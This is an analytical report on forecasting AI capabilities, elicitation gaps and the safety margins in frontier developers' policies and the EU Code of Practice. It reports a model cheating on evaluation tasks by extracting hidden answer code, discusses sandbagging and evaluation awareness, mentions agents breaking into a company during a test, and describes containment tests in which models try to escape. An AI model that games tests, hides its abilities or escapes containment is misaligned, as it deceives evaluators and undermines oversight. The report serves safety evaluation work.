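That condition had been met by April 2025, so on the experts' own reasoning the risk had already risen from 0.3% to 1.5% while most of them thought the change was years away. The trial, which used models from about the same time, found no clear benefit for novices. The two findings are compatible because the trial did not test trained biologists, who know how to handle cells and might gain a lot from a model that can diagnose a failed experiment. But the experts' estimate of the increase depended on guesses about who would use the model and what was stopping them before.

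The forecasters expected risk to rise more slowly than laboratory success. After the forecasters learned the results of the trial, Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%, about twice their estimate of 0.3% before the trial.

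Much of the risk also depends on things other than the model's abilities. Experts in the earlier survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. When they assumed the same AI ability but added safeguards on the models and compulsory checks by companies that sell DNA, their estimate fell to 0.4%, about a third as high.

Nobody can check these percentages the way they can check a test score. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, that will fit both estimates, since the lower one implies a 99.7% chance of that outcome and the higher one 98.5%. Experts may therefore never learn that their estimates for the last link were badly wrong.

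Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the same gap between test scores and real-world performance. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably answer about 60% of similar questions correctly. But attackers don't draw their tasks from that set, and they may find approaches that the testers never tried. Real-world performance could therefore be much better than the score suggests, although in the laboratory trial it seems to have been worse.

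### How much error to plan for

For test scores about a year ahead, past forecasts support planning for an error of at least a factor of 2 or 3. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, close to the 2.5 for Bravo's yield, and the slower hacking trend would have been off by a factor of about 2 after a year. For two years ahead, the hacking trend supports planning for a factor of at least 4. These minimums come from very few cases, and there is no good evidence about how large the worst errors get.

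Errors in forecasts of scores are easier to compare as ratios of odds than as ratios of the scores themselves, because scores can't go above 100%. A score of 14% means about 0.16 successes for each failure, and a score of 33% means about 0.49, three times as many. An error of the same size would turn a forecast of 50% into 75%, or one of 80% into 92%. A developer could apply this ratio to its own forecasts without getting a score above 100%.

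Forecasts of when models will reach a capability have a worse record. A developer that had aimed to finish its biological safeguards five years before the experts' median date would still have been late. With an error that large, tests on each new model are a much better trigger for safeguards than calendar dates, as long as the tests are frequent enough.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that forecasts of a model's capabilities can be made reliable. Developers hope to see a precursor, a weaker version of a dangerous ability, early enough to prepare. But the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than they expect, so a model could gain both between one round of tests and the next. Both could also appear together, for instance if a single improvement in training produces them. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can rule out either possibility. But their evidence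 does not show how often these things happen, and for abilities that have improved steadily, regular testing would give some warning.

The hacking trend shows how faster progress can shorten such a warning. If a developer thinks danger begins with tasks four times as long as its current model can manage, it has 16 months to prepare at a doubling time of 8 months, but only a little over 9 months at a doubling time of 4.7. The same margin in task length then gives the developer over 40% less time than it was counting on.

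Better forecasts of test scores would improve forecasts of harm only slightly, because the step from scores to harm has the larger error, which dominates when the two are combined. Suppose score forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the step from scores to harm by a factor of 5 (invented figures, though not far from those in the table). If the errors are lognormal and independent, the whole forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.8. Perfect knowledge of the scores would reduce that only to 5, whereas reducing the error in the last step to a factor of 2 would reduce it to 2.7. This is a good reason to fund more laboratory trials, with newer models and enough participants to detect a doubling.

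## How far can tests understate what an AI model can do?

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of forecasting what it will do, but a test gives only a lower bound on the model's abilities. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do so, but a model that fails may still succeed next month for someone who writes a better prompt, gives it better tools, trains it a little further or pays for more computing time on each attempt. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get and the best score anyone could get from the same model.

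Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which a model's test score was far below what it could achieve. On a hacking test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, programming errors that let data spill into memory it should not reach. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the program that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. The success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. The change from 5% to 71% multiplied the odds of success by about 47, while the forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was wrong by a factor of 3.

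### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such gains by how much more training computation would produce the same improvement. If a technique raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take five times as much training computation, the technique has a gain of 5.

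Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. In one case, a small model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a specially trained copy of it picked the one most likely to be right. Together they beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. Training the copy used only about 0.05% of the small model's original training computation, but each final answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

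These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that made their techniques look good. The gain also looks huge on any test where extra training hardly helps. One of their calculations gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these figures implausible. The techniques date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built some of them into their models. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they answer, so testers get much of the gain from reasoning by default.

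Even a gain of 5 can use up much of a safety margin. Suppose a developer believes a model is safe until its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) has grown tenfold. A technique with a gain of 5 would use up 70% of that margin on a logarithmic scale, and two such techniques would exceed it if their gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are usually smaller than the product of the individual gains. They recommend testing with the best techniques available and still acting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, because other people will find new techniques after release.

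### One model, 17.5% and 99.9%

More recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each screen and sends its moves back to the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly at first. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

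OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found an even larger gap when it tried both approaches on a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a set of games that is not fully public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
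|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning, but only 62.7% with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. A bigger budget doesn't explain the gap, since the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the other about $26,000.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, which is sensible for comparing them. A safety test has to measure what a capable user could get from the model, so the higher score matters more. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

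If these scores were simple success rates, the better setup would have multiplied the odds of success by 4 for Sol and by almost 600 for Astra. A margin that allowed for a factor of 600 would be useless, because it would treat a model that scored 2% as though it might score 92%. Spending $19,000 to run the better setup is much better than keeping a margin that wide.

Outsiders can build better setups too. Strands Agents, which makes software for connecting models to tools, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The company reported this score itself, and a score on the public games would not be directly comparable with an official one. If the claim is even roughly right, a developer relying on the official score would have badly underestimated a model its customers already had.

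### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

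Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
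| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting range was almost 900 times the bottom. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than 5 times the bottom. Long horizons are hard to measure because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

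The largest time-horizon estimate is about 24 times the smallest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, so a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours would have to add them if METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, but could wait if METR counted those attempts as failures.

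How to score cheating depends on the danger being assessed. Counting it as success overstates Sol's ability to write software, because finding the answer isn't the same as solving the problem, but counting it as failure may understate that ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly. If the danger is hacking, getting into a hidden test suite is itself evidence of skill.

METR turned to other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgment seems reasonable, though some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which developed Sol.

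Estimates also become unstable when a model has almost mastered a test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated a time horizon of 150 minutes for tasks that Astra answered without writing out any reasoning. The test had few long tasks, so the analysis added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate by a factor of 8, to about 19 minutes.

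METR added longer tasks in November 2026, which should help at the top of the range. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### No failures in 300 trials

Testers can try a model hundreds or thousands of times before release, while the public may use it billions of times. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon 300 times, and it refuses every time. If it helped with 1% of such requests, it would have only a 4.9% chance of refusing all 300. Like the reactor engineers' 299 runs, the 300 refusals therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. But the rate could still be just under 1%, which would produce almost 10,000 harmful answers in a million such requests.

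As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. This assumes the test requests resemble the ones people will make.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model that refuses a request once may still answer it if someone sends it ten thousand times, so they estimate each request's chance of getting a harmful answer on a single try, which they call its elicitation probability. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

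Suppose that ten of 1,000 test requests each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of them has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent falls from 6 for the worst 1% of requests to 4 for the worst 0.1%. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same ratio, here two-thirds, each time the number of requests grows tenfold. It would fall to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore get a harmful answer about one time in 60, even though the test may not have produced any.

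Jones and colleagues turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. They tested this method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that assumed a lognormal curve. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. As with the physicists' measurements, a few very large errors account for much of the total error.

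Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging because whole answers are closer to what an attacker would see.

The method accounts for a larger number of requests, but not for the way attackers change their requests when a model refuses, which Jones and colleagues did not test. They also forecast at most a thousandfold increase in requests, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would have been too expensive.

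### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), treats this kind of behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

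OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that a model's measured awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. METR also observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly on purpose, so neither finding shows how much, if at all, this awareness lowered scores.

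If a model recognised 20.6% of its tasks as tests and deliberately failed all of those, a true success rate of 50% would appear as about 40%. A safety factor of 1.3 would cover that. But tests for dangerous abilities may be easier to recognise than ordinary work. If a model recognised all of them, it could score zero. Multiplying zero by a safety factor still gives zero, so the factor would be as useless as it was for the fallout forecast at Rongelap.

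More trials don't help either. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 10% chance that it would hide the ability in tests if it had it. Even if the tests always detect an ability that the model doesn't hide, a clean result leaves a 2.4% chance that the model has it, however many trials are run.

Testers can try to train a model out of sandbagging by fine-tuning it on tasks with known answers. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for familiar skills, such as exploiting known security flaws. It can't work for skills beyond human ability, because nobody has examples to train on.

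Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR took some comfort from Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not traditionally get before a release.

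### Scores that are too high

Some tests overstate what a model can do. Test questions can get into the training data along with their answers, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and can really solve 40% of the rest, it scores 58%. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, recommends removing overlaps between test and training data before comparing models. Faulty tests can overstate or understate ability. A wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake as the key.

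Even a clean test may be easier than the work it represents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models complete only much shorter research tasks than METR's chart implies. He attributes this to tests favouring tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR's November results give him some support. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

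Naam may well be right about ordinary work, but a safety margin has to allow for what a determined attacker could get from a model, and data on ordinary use don't measure that.

A test score that is too high errs on the side of caution, but it can still lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, or lead its staff to ignore high scores. It also doesn't make up for a score that is too low on a different test. For example, a biology score inflated by contamination doesn't offset a hacking score lowered by a poor scaffold.

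### Which errors can a margin absorb?

Developers can set a margin to cover an error if they can estimate roughly how large it might be. The 3/*n* rule gives such an estimate for the error that comes from running a limited number of trials, as long as real requests resemble the test ones. Gains from techniques discovered after release are harder to judge, but estimates like those of Davidson and colleagues give at least a starting point. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that developers could keep a smaller margin if they monitored how people used a model after release and could block risky improvements.

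Testers should fix known faults in a test rather than rely on a safety margin to cover them. If a harness discards a model's reasoning, they should use one that doesn't. If a model can read the answers, they should hide the answers better and repeat the task. They also need a better test for evaluation awareness, because nobody can yet say how much ability a model might hide.

The Frontier Model Forum lists comparing a new model with an older one that proved safe as a common approach. This avoids the elicitation gap only if testing understates both models equally. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, changing the harness helped Astra far more than Sol, although Sol's figures were for the public games. Two models could therefore get similar scores on the standard harness and still differ greatly in what a skilled user could do with them.

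Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests for misuse work only if testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous abilities out of a model. Developers can give testers an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training or the chance to fine-tune the model. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one. The testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), because attackers can then do everything the testers did and have more time.

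A developer could measure part of its elicitation gap. It could test each model in the usual way before release, then pay people to spend six months looking for better setups for it. Comparing the best later score with the score at release would give an error ratio. After several models, the developer would have a record like those Shlyakhter collected, and could base a margin on it. That margin would still be too small if attackers found a setup that the developer's searchers had missed.

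## What margins do AI developers and the EU require?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to be the only leading AI developer that has published a safety margin as a number. It published a factor of 6 and dropped that figure after 13 months. Google DeepMind and OpenAI use warning levels but don't state how far below the dangerous level these are. A European Union code of practice, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires a margin but lets the developer choose its size.

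### Four-fold steps and a six-fold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to tighten its security before training a level 3 model, and to pause if it wasn't ready.

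To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice that a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability before it got there. A serious test takes a long time and usually requires fine-tuning, and the model may gain new abilities during testing. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability it was worried about. It measured the gap in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computation. It planned to test after every 4-fold increase in effective compute and aimed for a 6-fold buffer between the trigger and the level of concern.

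Suppose the level of concern is 60 units of effective compute, so the tests should trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10 units and it passes. The next test, at just under 40 units, triggers. The model can then grow by a factor of only 60/40, or 1.5, before it reaches the level of concern. In the best case, a test comes at exactly 10 units and the full factor of 6 is left.

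How long that lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a remaining factor of *m* lasts

days left = 365 × ln *m* / ln *g*

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of 9-fold yearly growth, which combines a threefold increase in computation with a threefold increase in the efficiency of methods. Doubling that rate of progress would mean 81-fold yearly growth, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would happen in one.

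| Yearly growth in effective compute | Worst case (factor of 1.5 left) | Middle case (factor of 3 left) | Best case (factor of 6 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 67 days | 183 days | 298 days |
| 15-fold | 55 days | 148 days | 241 days |
| 81-fold | 34 days | 91 days | 149 days |

The worst case requires a sudden jump in effective compute, because Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If effective compute grows smoothly, 9-fold a year, it rises only about 1.7-fold between quarterly tests, which leaves a margin of about 3.5-fold.

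A large training run is such a jump, because the new model starts from nothing. Suppose a run uses computation at a steady rate, passes the trigger level on day 15 and would reach the level of concern on day 90. In the worst case, the next tests start on day 60, which leaves 30 days to run them, read the results and stop training. Anthropic wanted the buffer to be large enough for training to continue safely in the meantime.

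The buffer also had to cover techniques that people discovered after a test. A technique with a gain of 5, like several that Davidson and colleagues found, would use up the whole buffer in the worst case and nearly all of it in the best case. Anthropic tried to limit this problem by testing with close to the best techniques it knew. It also counted a model as level 3 if further work, at less than 1% of the cost of training the model, could make it dangerous.

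If a test triggered and the stronger security was ready, Anthropic would switch on the security and continue training. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. Staff could replace a test that turned out to be too cautious, but only after updating the policy. If the model was close to level 3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed level 3, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

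This scheme is well designed because it has a limit, a trigger, a test interval shorter than the buffer, and a plan for what to do at each point, which is more than many engineering rules of thumb provide. Its weakness is the factor of 6.

### Where is six-fold below?

No published method can show that a test triggers at exactly one-sixth of the effective compute at which a given danger begins. Testers would need to know the score at which the danger begins and how quickly scores rise with effective compute between the trigger and that score.

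Suppose a developer believes a model becomes dangerous when it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The developer sets the trigger at 20%, or odds of 0.25 to 1, a sixth as high. If the odds of success rise in proportion to effective compute, the buffer is 6-fold, as intended. If the odds rise with the square of effective compute, the buffer is only the square root of 6, or about 2.4-fold. That is less than the 4-fold increase in effective compute allowed between tests, so a model could pass one test and, by the next, have about 1.6 times the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous.

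The testers would have to work out which of these is true using only models that score below 20%, and test scores often don't follow a smooth trend. They could check the buffer only after a model had reached the danger level, by looking up how a model with a sixth of its effective compute had scored.

Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the 6-fold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so its staff relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

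### From a number to an argument

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, kept the 4-fold test interval but extended the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods. The new version also dropped the 6-fold buffer. Instead, Anthropic would argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from a dangerous level, using informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add.

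Without the buffer, the testing interval alone isn't enough to calculate the worst case, which also depends on how far below the danger level the tests trigger. If they still triggered well below that level, removing the buffer changed little, but if they triggered only at that level, a model could be almost 4-fold past it before anyone tested it again.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers pause alone, it argues, careless ones will set the pace.

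Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It says it remains free to pause in other cases.

| Version | When Anthropic assesses its models | Required gap below the danger |
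|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold in effective compute |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Every 4-fold rise, or 6 months of improvements after training | "Sufficiently far" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some models | No fixed gap |

In version 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, because AI is developing too quickly. It relies instead on written arguments about each risk. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

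Testing at fixed time intervals works poorly if progress accelerates. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it triples between two reports six months apart. If it grew 81-fold a year, it would rise 9-fold between reports, more than the entire old buffer. The extra analyses could make up for this, but only if Anthropic recognises in time that a model is significantly more capable.

One threshold in the policy, for AI that speeds up AI research, does have a number. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is partly due to automation. The word "expect" works somewhat like a margin, since it lets Anthropic act on a forecast before the doubling appears in its data. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

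It is still unclear how far in advance Anthropic should act. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. That 1.5% gap is almost certainly smaller than the error in the estimate. The policy includes a note that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, but does not set any.

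Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026, when the latest dated entry Zinner found on the policy page was the August risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

Anthropic has since adopted a time margin. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that from late November 2026 the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such speed limits among its five proposed principles for legislation.

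At 9-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises about 9% in 14 days and between 44% and 72% in 60 to 90 days. The longer wait is close to the 67 days that the 2023 scheme left in its worst case, but the two margins serve different purposes. A waiting period gives people time to study a model before they use it to help build the next one, but it begins only once the first model exists, however dangerous that model is.

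### Google DeepMind's buffer and OpenAI's levels

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger protections. In that first version, the company aimed to test its models after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" tests with an adequate "safety buffer", but did not say how large the buffer should be.

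Google DeepMind's tests were 6-fold apart, so it needed a buffer larger than 6-fold. A 6-fold buffer like Anthropic's would have left no margin in the worst case.

Google DeepMind removed the 6-fold interval in February 2025. Its tests now have an alert threshold, a result indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or move the threshold if faster progress makes the buffer between the threshold and the critical level too small. This is a better definition than a fixed factor because the buffer has to grow when progress speeds up or tests become less frequent. At 9-fold yearly growth, for example, a developer that tested every six months would need a buffer of at least 3-fold, plus an allowance for error. Outsiders can't calculate the buffer Google DeepMind needs without knowing its test interval, expected rate of progress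 and allowance for error.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a set of markers called tracked capability levels. A marker below a critical level can act as an earlier trigger. How much warning it gives depends on how quickly models move from the marker to the critical level, which the company would have to forecast.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, planned tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than either of the others. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for each type of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during development of a Critical one. For hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws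 in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

For its automated tests, OpenAI chooses scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores that high, an internal advisory group reviews all the evidence and recommends whether to treat the model as past the threshold. Reaching the High level also gives some warning before the Critical level, but OpenAI did not state how far apart the two should be.

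OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safety reviews before research, use by its own staff, and release. OpenAI also now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

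Sandboxes (isolated computer environments) and monitoring guard against a different error from the one a capability buffer covers. They may still prevent harm if a model turns out to be more capable than its tests suggested, but they need their own margin because a more capable model is also better at escaping. OpenAI tests containment by having its strongest models try to break out, which shows whether it holds against those models but not whether it will hold against later ones.

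### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models, which the EU's AI Act describes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin when it does so. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

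- the sources of the risk, such as abilities that the model gains after the assessment
- the assessment itself, including tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
- the safeguards, which people or the model itself may get around or switch off.

This is a good list. It covers the elicitation gap and includes something like Shlyakhter's records of past errors, which none of the three companies' frameworks clearly includes. But the Code doesn't give a number for the margin or a method for combining the allowances, and the choice of method can determine the result.

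Suppose a developer thinks danger begins with hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and its model can manage 5-hour tasks, a factor of 8 below that. If the length of tasks the model can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow by a factor of 2.4 before the next assessment in six months. The developer allows another factor of 2 for weak elicitation and a factor of 2 for the record of past errors (both invented figures). Multiplying all three gives 9.7, which is more than 8, so the margin is too small and the risk is unacceptable. But if the last two are combined as independent lognormal errors, they give a factor of about 2.7 instead of 4. The total is then 6.5, and the risk from the same model is acceptable. Both calculations seem to satisfy the wording of Measure 4.1.

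The allowance for failed safeguards doesn't fit into either calculation. If an attacker gets past a filter, more people can use the abilities the model already has, but the length of the tasks it can complete doesn't increase. A developer would have to estimate that risk separately and then explain how it affects the decision.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply until the EU has formal technical standards. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

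The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

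Any fine would be for breaking the Act, since the Code is only a way of complying with it. The Commission would probably have to argue that a margin was not "appropriate" in order to object to it, and a developer could reply that the Code does not specify a better one. The Commission could still make a strong case against a developer that left out one of the listed uncertainties.

The signatories' public policies describe their margins in different terms. Google DeepMind uses a safety buffer and alert thresholds, OpenAI uses indicator scores and expert judgement, and Anthropic makes a written argument about each risk. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets a numerical limit, allowing release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. That limit is easy to check, but it applies to how often the model answers such requests, not to how far its abilities fall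 below a dangerous level. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to get an answer.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Any signatory could therefore have given the Office a figure without publishing it.

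### Can anyone check a margin without a number?

The main criticism of the newer policies is that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept to them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, called Anthropic's 2024 version a step backwards because it replaced precisely defined thresholds with more qualitative descriptions. Zinner makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to treat a threshold as met because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen.

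Anthropic's disclosures from 2024 support the critics. The company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It could report the delay because the policy set an interval of three months. A requirement to show that a model is "sufficiently far" from danger gives no number to check against. The factor of 6 was useful for the same reason. Anthropic had to admit that it could not show it had the buffer, and readers learned something important about the tests.

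The developers reply that the early numbers implied a precision that the tests lacked. In its changelog, Anthropic calls a precise buffer an aspirational goal that the science of testing is too immature to support. It adds that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be far too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. A developer that had to defend a factor of 6 might also choose tests that made the factor easy to calculate instead of tests that resembled real attacks.

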